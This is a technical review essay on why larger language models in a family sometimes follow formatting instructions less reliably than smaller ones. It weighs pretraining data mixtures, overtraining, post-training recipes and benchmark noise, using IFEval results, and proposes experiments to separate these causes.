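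Qwen3's results show that preference training doesn't have to cause this problem. Stage 4 of its training included a reward model trained on human preferences, yet the 32B model's length-control score rose from 70.6 to 73.5 with thinking mode on and from 84.9 to 87.3 with it off. The same stage rewarded the model for following length instructions, which may have cancelled out any bias. These figures cover only one model size, so they can't show whether the bias grows with scale.

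Comparing upper and lower word limits would be more informative. If larger models had a stronger length bias, they would fail "less than 500 words" more often than smaller models but pass "at least 400 words" more often. If they were just worse at following instructions, they would fail both more often.

### How much instruction data is enough?

Training on constraints can restore compliance, and small models may benefit most. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve instruction following in models of several sizes. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the largest gain on IFEval, 21.6%, while the 7B model gained 5.0 points. An 8B reasoning model reached 87.1%. Such training could narrow the differences in scores within a model family, since models with high scores have less room to improve.

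More training data doesn't always help, though. *DecIF* (Hui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write instructions with one to five constraints each, then kept only the responses that passed a checklist of yes-or-no questions. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 90,000 examples, IFEval scores rose at first, then levelled off or fell, while scores on FollowBench, where GPT-4o judges the responses, kept rising. Training on 30,000 examples gave the best balance across the tests.

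Hui and colleagues suspect overfitting to rules that a program can check. This is plausible because they took most of their constraint types from IFEval, and a model trained on a narrow set of rules may soon have little left to learn from them. *SEIF* (2026) found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning. Its model improved from 73.9% to 77.4% on IFEval with one pass through the data at each of three stages, but only to 75.8% with three passes. Schedules with extra passes at just one stage reached 78.6%, so the timing of extra passes may matter as much as their number.

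Han and Huang found that training on a full instruction dataset gave higher IFEval scores than training on smaller subsets chosen for quality. This needn't contradict *DecIF*, because a general dataset may contain few examples with strict constraints, and cutting it down could remove many of them.

The kind of training data can matter more than the amount. Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.0% on IFEval after training on 10,000 ordinary chatbot conversations, and 71.0% after training on 10,000 *DecIF* examples.

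None of this explains a difference between siblings unless their developer gave them different data or the same data affected them differently. Hui and colleagues tested the second possibility by training several base models on the same 30,000 examples. The Tulu 3 data is an open instruction-following dataset, and the *DecIF* responses came from either Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen3-32B. These are prompt-level strict scores on IFEval:

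| Training data | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 60.3 | 69.0 |
| *DecIF*, Llama responses | 76.2 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 72.3 |
| *DecIF*, Qwen responses | 74.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 | – | – |
| *DecIF*, Qwen responses with long reasoning | 74.9 | 78.2 | 79.5 | – | – |

The larger model scores higher in every comparison. The Gemma 3 result is especially useful because Google's own 12B model scored 1.3 points lower than its 4B model. When both sizes were trained on the same data, the 12B model led by seven to nine points. This suggests that Google's result came from differences in post-training, or from chance at scores close to 90%, rather than from a general weakness in the larger model.

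Long reasoning changed scores by less than a point here. RedStar lost 25 points after training on a similar number of examples, but those were maths and coding problems, whereas every *DecIF* example included constraints to follow. Reasoning training may lower scores mainly when it leaves out instruction following.

Hui and colleagues also tested the released Qwen3-32B model with thinking turned off and got 84.8%, compared with Alibaba's 83.2%. Alibaba's score for the 14B model was also 84.8%, so the 1.6-point gap between the two models is no larger than the difference between two measurements of the 32B model.

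The choice of data can still make a smaller model outscore a larger one from the same family on other tests. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, a general test of language models, Qwen3 models trained on the Tulu 3 data scored 53.1 at 4B, 41.3 at 8B and 44.9 at 14B. Those trained on the *DecIF* data with Llama responses scored 50.7, 53.7 and 61.1. Some of that reversal may be luck, since there was only one training run at each size, but training models on identical data doesn't guarantee that the larger one will follow instructions better.

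## Can pretraining data make the larger model worse?

Pretraining data can determine which format a model uses by default, and two sizes trained on the same data can end up with different defaults. Larger models also learn some unhelpful habits faster than smaller ones as pretraining continues. But the experiments behind these findings didn't test whether models could switch formats on request, so they don't show that data makes a larger model worse at following formatting instructions. When Hui and colleagues gave several sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 the same instruction tuning, the larger model always scored higher on IFEval, which is evidence against that claim.

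### Three versions of the hypothesis

The claim that training data caused the larger model to do worse is too vague to test, but more specific versions of it lead to different predictions. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Version | How it would work | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger habits | A larger model fits the common formats in its training text more closely and departs from them less readily | Compliance falls with size if the training text rarely breaks the convention |
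| Different defaults | The text contains several formats for the same job, and size affects which one becomes dominant | The larger model is worse at some formats and better at others |
| Less effective tuning | More pretraining makes the same amount of later tuning less effective | After identical tuning, a late checkpoint complies less often than an early one |

An obvious objection is that models in the same family usually train on the same text. If that text lowers both models' compliance by ten points, the gap between them stays the same. For a data mixture M, let

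gap(M) = compliance of the larger model trained on M − compliance of the smaller model trained on M

Pretraining data can explain a negative gap only if a different data mixture would have made the gap zero or positive. The mixture must therefore affect the two model sizes differently. Size and data are then both causes, since changing either could remove the gap.

### How a stronger habit could reverse the order

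The invented "prios" example earlier showed how a habit can outgrow the prompt's influence. A second invented example adds the data mixture. A prompt asks for bare JSON, but most of the JSON in the training text was inside code fences. Let h be the model's learned preference for the fence, in log-odds, and p the instruction's push towards bare JSON. Then

compliance = 1 / (1 + e^(h − p))

If 95% of the JSON in the training text has a fence, the odds of a fence are 19 to 1 and the log-odds are 2.94. Suppose the smaller model learns half of that preference and the larger one 90%. The larger model also uses the prompt better, so its p is 3.5 and the smaller model's is 3.0. The last two rows show the same models trained on text in which only 60% of the JSON has a fence.

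| JSON with a fence | Model | Habit, h | Instruction, p | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | smaller | 1.47 | 3.0 | 82% |
| 95% | larger | 2.65 | 3.5 | 70% |
| 60% | smaller | 0.20 | 3.0 | 94% |
| 60% | larger | 0.36 | 3.5 | 96% |

With the first mixture, the habit grows by 1.18 from the smaller model to the larger one, while the instruction's push grows by only 0.5, so compliance falls. Given these numbers, the larger model does worse whenever more than about 78% of the JSON has a fence.

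The percentages apply when the model chooses a format at random according to its probabilities. With greedy decoding, both models would follow this instruction every time, because p is greater than h in every row. Whether the effect is visible could therefore depend on the sampling settings.

A larger model should also be better at learning exceptions. If the training text contained many requests for bare JSON followed by bare JSON, the larger model would learn that pattern more closely, and p would rise. So this version of the hypothesis holds only if the usual format is common in the training text and requests to avoid it are rare. The earlier GPT-2 experiment on rare negations fits this.

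Gao and Gao's measurements on Qwen3 base models count against this version, since the prompt's influence grew faster than the habit.

### Habits that grow during pretraining

If a habit comes from the training text, it should get stronger as the model trains on more of that text. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested this on Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They tested each model at eight checkpoints, from 4 billion tokens to the end of training, on ten Inverse Scaling Prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true statements to popular misconceptions.

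They then fitted this equation to the results for each task:

accuracy = a + b₁·log(size) + b₂·log(tokens) + b₃·log(size)·log(tokens)

A negative b₃ means that further training hurts larger models more, or helps them less. The table gives each effect divided by its standard error. Values beyond about 2.4 in either direction are statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

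| Task | Size | Training tokens | Size and tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | −10.05 | −11.34 | −9.71 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | −3.20 | −9.58 | −6.37 |
| Hindsight Neglect | −4.22 | −4.69 | −2.88 |
| TruthfulQA, one true option | −10.90 | −11.45 | −2.97 |
| TruthfulQA, several true options | −24.72 | −23.89 | −12.02 |
| Redefine | 0.60 | −0.79 | −1.53 |
| Sig Figs | −0.59 | −0.74 | −1.46 |
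| Resisting Correction | 5.13 | 5.63 | −1.89 |

On the first five tasks, accuracy fell as model size increased and as training continued, and it fell faster in the larger models. Memo Trap best illustrates the strong-habit explanation because its tempting answer is a memorised quotation. The decline is consistent with similar Memo Trap results from companies that trained their models on different corpora.

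Resisting Correction asks the model to copy a sentence with its errors. Here, by contrast, accuracy mostly rose with size and training, and only the 12B model got worse as training continued. McKenzie and colleagues saw a similar fall late in training in Anthropic's models, at 52 billion parameters but not at 13 billion. A habit may therefore start to outweigh the prompt only above a certain size, which may differ between families. As training continued, accuracy also fell on Redefine in the two largest Pythia models and on Repetitive Algebra in the largest, although the equation showed no significant effect for either task.

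These significance levels are overstated because the analysis treats 64 results as independent. The results come from only eight training runs, and neighbouring checkpoints of one model are bound to be similar. The Memo Trap effects are large enough to remain significant despite this, but weaker ones, such as the combined effect for Hindsight Neglect, may not.

The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so the larger ones must have learned something different from it. But Michaelov and Bergen never changed the mixture of training text, so their results can't show whether other text would have prevented the decline. They also chose tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse, and none of these tasks involved an output format.

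In the Llama 3.1 family, IFEval scores rise with every increase in model size. The closely related Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as Pythia, so if habits simply got stronger with more text, recent families should have severe problems. Better use of the prompt, or better post-training, must more than make up for any stronger habits on IFEval.

### Two sizes, one mixture, different formats

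The most direct evidence that size and data interact comes from Zhao, Meterez and colleagues' *Echo Chamber* (2025). They pretrained their own models because developers often keep their training data secret. Alibaba, for instance, hasn't disclosed the synthetic maths and code data it used for Qwen, so outsiders can't trace a Qwen model's behaviour back to those data.

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The training text contained documents about mathematics and worked solutions from up to three collections, each with a format that a program could recognise:

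| Collection | Problems | Format of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | a Python function, always with the same name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | ordinary prose with a boxed answer |

They then used reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the format. If a solution was code, the scoring program ran it to get the answer.

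The 150M model trained on all three collections at first answered in a mixture of formats. Within one pass through the questions, it was writing almost only TinyGSM functions, and its accuracy rose most over the same period. But by the end of training it had become slightly less likely to get a question right at least once in 64 attempts, so it had lost some useful variety.

The 1B model trained on the same text went the other way and settled on prose. This was its least common format at the start, and its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at that point. Other mixtures gave these results:

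| Solutions in the pretraining text | 150M model settles on | 1B model settles on |
|---|---|---|
| All three collections | TinyGSM code | prose |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code | prose |
| TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code | OpenMathInstruct1 code |
| TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 code | – |

The 1B result in the third row is a little uncertain. The chart's caption lists the output as OpenMathInstruct1 code, but the text groups this model with those that ended up writing prose. The caption is more plausible, because this mixture left out the collection with prose solutions.

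The bottom two rows show that data matters even when model size stays the same. With four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the 150M model began by using the OpenMathInstruct1 format 62% of the time and the TinyGSM format 28% of the time, but it settled on TinyGSM. With eight copies, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM was again more accurate, yet the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up less accurate than the model trained on four copies. So a model doesn't always settle on the format it uses most at the start, or on the most accurate one.

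Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 1B model prefers prose because it is better able to reason in ordinary language, while the 150M model relies on simple, predictable code. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives a possible mechanism. In that study, small models that had learned two ways of reasoning went through reinforcement learning on different mixtures of two kinds of problem. They learned to use the method that suited each problem, so they used a method more often when more of the problems suited it. If prose suits a 1B model's abilities and code suits a 150M model's, the same reward could push them towards different formats. But this doesn't easily explain the run with eight copies, in which the less accurate format became dominant.

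The training method also affects how completely one format takes over. A stronger penalty for moving away from the pretrained model let the 150M model keep some prose solutions, with similar accuracy. Repeatedly fine-tuning the original model on its own correct solutions produced only a mild preference for one format. GRPO also favoured one format but was less stable, and in one run the model switched from prose to TinyGSM partway through. Given that instability, repeated runs at each size would make the size effect more convincing.

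### A default format is different from a refusal to change

None of these prompts asked for a particular format, so the 1B model's use of prose doesn't show that it would have written prose if asked for a Python function. Reinforcement learning may have made the model's format harder to change, or it may have changed only its default format.

Different defaults can still produce a gap on a compliance test. Suppose both models obey a format request 70% of the time and otherwise use their default format. If the prompt asks for a Python function in the TinyGSM style, which is the 150M model's default, that model passes every time and the 1B model passes 70% of the time. If the prompt asks for prose, which is the 1B model's default, the scores are reversed. A test with only one of these prompts would make one model look better at following instructions, although both obey equally often.

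This could happen with JSON if, for example, the larger model put its output in a code fence by default and the smaller model didn't. It seems less likely to explain the gap between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Both models can reason well in prose, so they probably don't differ in ability the way the 150M and 1B models may have. Alibaba also trained the 14B model to imitate larger models in the family, which should have passed on their default formats.

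Reinforcement learning can strengthen minor formatting habits too. Zhao and colleagues trained one 150M model only on TinyGSM, whose solutions begin by repeating the question inside quotation marks. The model first used a mixture of single and double quotation marks, then settled on one kind, even though the reward did not depend on punctuation. Training for right answers can therefore also make a model's formatting more uniform.

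### Does more pretraining make tuning less effective?

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case where more pretraining produced a worse assistant. They gave checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model, the same instruction tuning, adjusting the learning rate (the size of each training step) for each one. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of responses to user instructions, than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on several tests of knowledge and reasoning, although the untuned model had kept improving with more pretraining.

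They call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. To test that, they pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on up to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

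Their mathematical model shows how this can happen. A simple network learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Let σₙ be the strength of feature n, d the number of dimensions and γ² the variance of the noise. Learning one more feature changes the loss after noise by

change in loss ≥ (2dγ² − σₙ)·σₙ

If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 1.0 can lower the loss by up to 0.5, and one of strength 0.6 by up to 0.06. A feature of strength 0.4 raises the loss by at least 0.04. Early training brings large gains that outweigh the extra sensitivity, but later gains are too small to do so.

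Overtraining is a poor explanation for a larger model doing worse, because the smaller model seems to decline first. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7B model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model came from OLMo 2, a later release, so it differs from OLMo-1B in more than size. But it makes sense that a small model would reach the limit sooner, since 3 trillion tokens is about 3,000 per parameter for a 1B model and only about 430 for a 7B one. If the decline depends on this ratio, it would begin at about 17 trillion tokens for a 7B model. In a family trained on equal amounts of text, overtraining would then increase the larger model's lead.

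*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) suggests that the learning rate, rather than the amount of text, may be the real cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on. In simpler networks, sharpness (roughly, how quickly the loss rises when the parameters change) tends to grow until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Lowering η from 0.001 to 0.0001 would raise that limit from 2,000 to 20,000. A sharper model loses more of its earlier abilities when further training changes its parameters.

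SmolLM3-3B is a useful test because its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning erased much more of the model's general ability once the rate began to fall. If the number of tokens were the main cause, the damage should have grown steadily. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues had also found that sharpness alone underestimates the damage from large changes. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a training method that avoids sharp solutions delayed overtraining in 60M-parameter models, which supports a role for sharpness.

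If a developer lowered the learning rate further for its larger model than for its smaller one, the larger model could be more fragile. The cause would then be the training recipe, even if both models had trained on the same text.

It isn't clear that fragility would reduce format compliance. Rofin and colleagues measured the loss of general abilities, and they describe overtrained models as quicker to learn new behaviour and to forget old behaviour. Such a model might learn a developer's formatting rules more easily, then lose them more easily in later training.

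In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that larger models lost a trained behaviour faster. They tuned Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters towards one behaviour, such as writing positive film reviews, then trained them on a little data showing the opposite. The larger models changed back faster at first and then levelled off, as did models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a pull back towards pretraining, but larger models might instead learn faster from the new examples. In Xu and colleagues' results on long writing, by contrast, the smaller model lost more.

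Other work suggests that more pretraining makes later training more effective. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Over the range they tested, performance followed

R = R₀ + B·log₁₀(C/C₀)

where C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the performance at a reference amount C₀. Each tenfold increase in C therefore adds B to the score. B was larger for models with more pretraining, so they started from a better position and also improved faster. A 1B language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text showed the same pattern.

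The two findings are compatible. Even at 200 billion tokens, that 1B model had been trained on less than a tenth as much text as OLMo-1B had when it began to decline. More pretraining may help later training for a long time before it starts to hurt. The later training also differed, since Springer and colleagues used supervised examples and Shen and colleagues measured the gains from reinforcement learning.

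### Experiments that change the mixture

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of model size and pretraining data. They pretrained 1B and 4B models on the same 50 billion tokens, then trained both on maths problems with reinforcement learning. The 4B model was more accurate before and after reinforcement learning, but it didn't gain more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the 1B model's pretraining substantially increased its gain. This addition raised both the total amount of text, by a fifth, and the share that was mathematical, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of quantity and content.

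If format training works the same way, adding examples of unusual formats to pretraining could help more than making the model larger. But this would explain why a smaller model follows formatting instructions better than a larger one from the same family only if the smaller model benefited more from those examples, and Bansal and colleagues didn't train the 4B model on the extra text.

*FineInstructions* (2026) turned ordinary documents into instructions with responses and used them for pretraining. Models with 300 million, 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters all did better with this text than with the same number of tokens from the strongest alternative. The tests measured knowledge and general response quality, so the larger models' ability to follow an exact format may not have changed in the same way.

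Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, came closer to the experiment needed to answer this question. They pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web pages, code and reference material, with web pages making up 25%, 45% or 65% of the text. They then gave every model the same instruction tuning and checked whether the pretraining mixture still made a difference.

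They measured this with correlations. A value of 1 would mean that the mixtures' scores before tuning perfectly predicted their scores afterwards, and 0 would mean that they predicted nothing. These are averages over 20 tests:

| | 240M | 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Confidence in the chosen answer | 0.66 | 0.41 |

After tuning, the mixture's effect on accuracy persisted slightly more in the larger model, but its effect on confidence persisted much less. If format preferences behave like confidence, tuning should override them more easily in the larger model, which would be evidence against the idea that larger models retain more of their pretraining. If they behave like accuracy, tuning should override them less easily, which would support that idea. With only nine mixtures, the correlation on any one test is very uncertain. Neither measure depends on how the model writes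 its answer, and a model can be confident that the answer is B and still present it in the wrong format.

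## Which experiments would separate a data-mixture cause from the others?

The decisive experiment would be to pretrain a small and a large model on each of two versions of the same text, one with less of the suspect format, and then post-train all four models the same way. If the data mixture causes the larger model's problem, changing the mixture will change the compliance gap between the two sizes. No published study appears to have done this with format compliance as the outcome. Tests that need fewer resources can rule out most of the other causes first, and researchers have already run several of them.

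### What each cause predicts

Suppose a larger model follows a format less often than a smaller model from the same family. For each possible cause, the table shows what should happen to that gap in each test if that cause alone were at work. The tests are ordered roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most.

| Test | Pretraining mixture | Post-training recipe | Long reasoning | Over-readiness to obey | Scoring | Chance |
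|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore the same outputs | stays | stays | stays | stays | goes | stays |
| Run again on new prompts | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | goes |
| Remove stray instructions from the input | stays | stays | stays | goes | stays | goes |
| Ask for the format explicitly | shrinks | shrinks | stays | stays | may go | goes |
| Add one demonstration | shrinks | shrinks | stays | may shrink | may go | goes |
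| Limit reasoning | stays | stays | goes | stays | may go | goes |
| Force valid syntax | goes | goes | goes | stays | may go | goes |
| Test the base models | already there | absent | absent | either | absent | absent |
| Give every size one post-training recipe | stays | goes | goes if the recipe has no long reasoning | may change | stays | goes |
| Swap recipes between sizes | stays | reverses | moves with the reasoning training | may change | stays | goes |
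| Reweight the pretraining mixture | goes | stays | stays | stays | stays | goes |

If the gap was only due to chance, it will disappear in almost every test, because most of them generate new outputs. A new prompt can then seem to fix a fault that never existed, so the repeat run should come early. The pretraining and post-training columns are identical for the first seven tests, so changing the prompt or scorer cannot distinguish those two causes. A real gap may also have several causes, in which case a test that removes one of them would shrink the gap without closing it.

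### Tests on finished models

Rescoring needs no new outputs and has already shown that several apparent gaps were false. Repeat runs take a little more compute. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran 14 models three times each and found that a model's IFEval score had an average standard deviation of 0.88 points between runs. They scored Qwen3-32B at 86.5% in one comparison and 87.4% in another. Qwen3-8B also scored 87.4%, so the two sizes were effectively tied. These runs all used the same prompts, so new prompts would add further variation.

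An explicit request, such as "do not use a code fence", or a solved example can show whether the larger model is able to produce the format once the instruction is clear. One solved example raised the score of the largest PaLM model that Wei and colleagues tested on all five tasks closest to formatting, although on Memo Trap and Redefine it still did not do much better than the smallest. Such an improvement shows that the model had the ability, but its earlier habit could have come from either stage of training.

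An experiment that limits reasoning has to limit it in both models, since the smaller one might gain just as much. Alibaba's IFEval scores already provide a simple version of this test. Turning thinking off didn't remove Qwen3-14B's small lead over the 32B model, so long reasoning doesn't seem to explain it. MathIF would be a better benchmark for this test, because the lead there was much wider.

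Software that forces valid JSON works by ruling out, at each step, every token that would break the syntax, and sharing the probability among the rest. This removes syntax errors whatever their cause, so the forced outputs themselves are little help. The probabilities before the correction are more useful. Let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens at step t. If the software samples from the rescaled probabilities, then

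compliance without forcing = average of Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T over many forced outputs

For example, if a model assigns 70% probability to opening a code fence and rarely breaks the format later, Z₁ is 0.3 and the other values are close to 1, so it would comply about 30% of the time. The individual values also show where each model departs from the format. A low first value points to a code fence or a greeting, while a low last value points to a comment after the closing bracket.

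### Comparing base and post-trained siblings

The most informative test without training uses four models: the base and post-trained versions of both sizes. For each one, a researcher would calculate

preference = log p(requested opening) − log p(usual opening)

When a prompt asks for bare JSON, the requested opening is a curly bracket and the usual one might be three backticks. If the larger base model's preference for the requested opening were 0.8 lower than the smaller one's, and the difference were still 0.8 after post-training, the gap would come from pretraining. If the base models were equal and the difference appeared only after post-training, that stage would be responsible. All four models should get the same plain-text prompt, because base models haven't learned the markers that separate turns in a chat.

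Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, made this kind of comparison for the variety of stories that models write. They used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. A language model labelled each story's location, genre, main character and five other features, and the team measured how much the labels varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the larger models mostly wrote less varied stories.

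The team also found that models wrote less varied stories when they fitted the post-training data more closely, and suggested that larger models lose more variety because they fit it better. If the same is true of formatting, a larger model could learn the narrow conventions of its post-training data more strongly than a smaller one. The test above could check this.

Several open families have the necessary models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes a model's use of what it already represents, compares six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their final versions. For three of them, it also uses checkpoints saved after each stage of post-training, which would show the stage at which a formatting gap first appears. Outside researchers can't run the test on the most suspicious pair, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, because Alibaba hasn't released the 32B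 base model.

A gap between base models would still not prove that the data mixture caused it, because size alone could produce one. Developers also now add post-training material to the later part of pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the last 100 billion tokens before they extended Olmo 3's context length, so even its base models have had some training in following instructions.

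### One post-training recipe for every size

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, has given several sizes of model nearly the same post-training. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at three sizes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) covers four sizes of Ai2's own OLMo 2. Olmo 3 has two sizes, each in a Think version that reasons at length and an Instruct version that doesn't. All of them went through fine-tuning on example responses, then preference tuning, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, then reinforcement learning. These are their IFEval scores after each stage:

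| Series | Size | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 8B | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Tülu 3 | 70B | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Tülu 3 | 405B | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 1B | 50.5 | 67.1 | 70.1 |
| OLMo 2 | 7B | 66.9 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 13B | 68.6 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 32B | 72.4 | 83.8 | 85.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 7B | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
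| Olmo 3 Think | 32B | 83.7 | 82.3 | 89.0 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 7B | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 32B | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |

The larger model scores higher in all 21 of the table's comparisons between neighbouring sizes at the same stage. The comparisons aren't independent, since each stage starts from the one before, but the result agrees with what Hui and colleagues found when they trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on identical data. With similar post-training, larger models follow IFEval's constraints at least as well as smaller ones.

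Training differed slightly between model sizes. The 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models were trained on one set of 939,104 prompts, and the 1B and 32B models on a revised set of 866,138. The two pairs also used different reinforcement learning algorithms. Tülu 3's 405B model was trained only on maths in its last stage, because constraint problems had helped little in early trials. Despite these differences, no larger model scored lower than a smaller one in the same family.

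The Think and Instruct rows also give evidence about long reasoning. After fine-tuning, the Think model scored 3.8 points below the Instruct model at 7B and 4.0 points below it at 32B. Training for reasoning therefore lowered scores by about the same amount at both sizes, and by the end of training the Think models were slightly ahead.

Training one size for longer can make a large difference. Ai2 first stopped the 32B Think model's reinforcement learning after 750 steps, then continued to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Its IFEval score rose from 89.0% to 93.8%, and its IFBench score from 47.6% to 68.1%. The 7B model scored 41.6% on IFBench, 26.5 points below Olmo 3.1, and 20.5 of those points came from the extra training. If Ai2 had continued training the 7B model instead, it might well have scored higher than the 32B model.

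### Swapping recipes between sizes

Lambert and colleagues' results also allow a swap, because they scored Meta's own versions of the same Llama 3.1 models on the same test:

| Post-training | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 80.6 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 83.2 | 86.0 |
| Hermes 3 (Nous Research) | – | 76.0 | 81.9 |

On IFEval, Tülu 3's post-training recipe produced a higher score than Meta's at 8B and a lower one at 70B. The 70B model led the 8B model by 7.4 points with Meta's recipe and by 0.8 with Tülu 3's. This 6.6-point difference is about two standard errors if the scores are independent. On a version of IFEval with new constraints, the 70B model's lead was again larger with Meta's recipe, at 8.4 points compared with 3.5.

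The swap can also make a smaller model score higher than a larger one. Tülu 3's 8B model scored 6.4 points higher than Hermes 3's 70B model, although both started from Llama 3.1 base models. A developer that used a weaker recipe for its larger model could release a family with the same reversal, which this test is designed to detect.

For Qwen3, the matching experiment would give the 14B model the four-stage training and the 32B model the distillation. Outsiders can train the 14B base model, but only Alibaba could apply the distillation to the 32B model. *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a training set of instructions with constraints, uses a related design for post-training data. It applies the same reinforcement learning method to the 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 models and varies the mixture of constraint types. Scores for each size and mixture would show whether some post-training data help one size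 more than the other.

### Finding the suspect text

Before changing the pretraining mixture, a researcher needs to know which part to change. Data attribution tries to identify the training examples behind a model's behaviour. The simplest method is a text search, which is possible only if the developer has released the data. Ettinger and colleagues released all of Olmo 3's data partly so that researchers could trace its reasoning back to the training text. A search might show that nearly all the JSON in a corpus is in code fences. But both the larger and smaller models were trained on that text, so the search wouldn't explain why only one adds the fence.

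Influence functions estimate what would have happened if training had given one document slightly more weight. Let m be a model's preference for the requested opening, as defined above, and L(z) the model's loss on document z. The gradient of each lists how much it changes with each parameter. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the trained model. Then

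effect of extra weight on z ≈ −(gradient of m)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of L(z))

A positive result means more weight on the document would have made the requested format more likely. For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes a tiny change to a model that has finished learning, whereas removing most of the fences from a corpus is a large change. A formatting habit probably comes from millions of documents that each have almost no effect, so ranking individual documents could miss it. Adding up the estimates for all the fenced JSON, separately for each model size, would be more useful.

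Retraining without a source of data gives a more reliable answer. Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned their 8B model with and without the synthetic data they had generated using invented personas, which included almost 30,000 instructions with IFEval-style constraints. Leaving out this data lowered the model's IFEval score from 72.8% to 53.6% but hardly changed its score on the version with new constraints (17.6% to 18.0%). The data had improved the model's handling of familiar constraints but not unfamiliar ones.

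Changing one data source at a time can reveal effects that one wouldn't guess from the topic of the data. Ettinger and colleagues started from 100,000 reasoning examples, which gave an IFEval score of 35.7%. Adding constraint examples raised the score to 70.4%, as one would expect. But adding a collection they class as maths also raised it, to 53.4%, and replacing the coding examples with another set lowered it to 26.6%.

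Lambert and colleagues also suspect that training data gave their models a habit of writing maths in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The models used it even on a test that didn't call for it, which interfered with their working and broke the answer extraction. They attribute this to the MATH benchmark, which they used during development and which often requires LaTeX. They didn't test this explanation by retraining without the LaTeX examples.

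Each of these ablations used only one model size, so it measures how much the data matter at that size. To explain a gap between a larger and a smaller model of the same family, a researcher would have to repeat the ablations at both sizes.

### Two sizes and two mixtures

The decisive experiment needs at least four models, half trained on an ordinary data mixture and half on one in which the suspect format is rarer. It is safest to make the second mixture by editing the first, for instance by deleting the code fences around a random half of the JSON examples, because replacing whole documents would change the topics as well as the format.

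An experiment on OLMo 2 shows how much the form of the training text can matter. Ai2 continued training a 7B model on TinyGSM, a set of maths problems with Python solutions that Zhao and colleagues also used. The model's score on 200 GSM8K questions fell from 28.5% to 25.0%. Training on a version with the solutions rewritten as prose instead raised the score to 65.5%. The prose version was about twice as long, so the form may not account for the whole difference.

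The quantity to estimate is the interaction of size and mixture:

interaction = (large − small with the reweighted mixture) − (large − small with the ordinary mixture)

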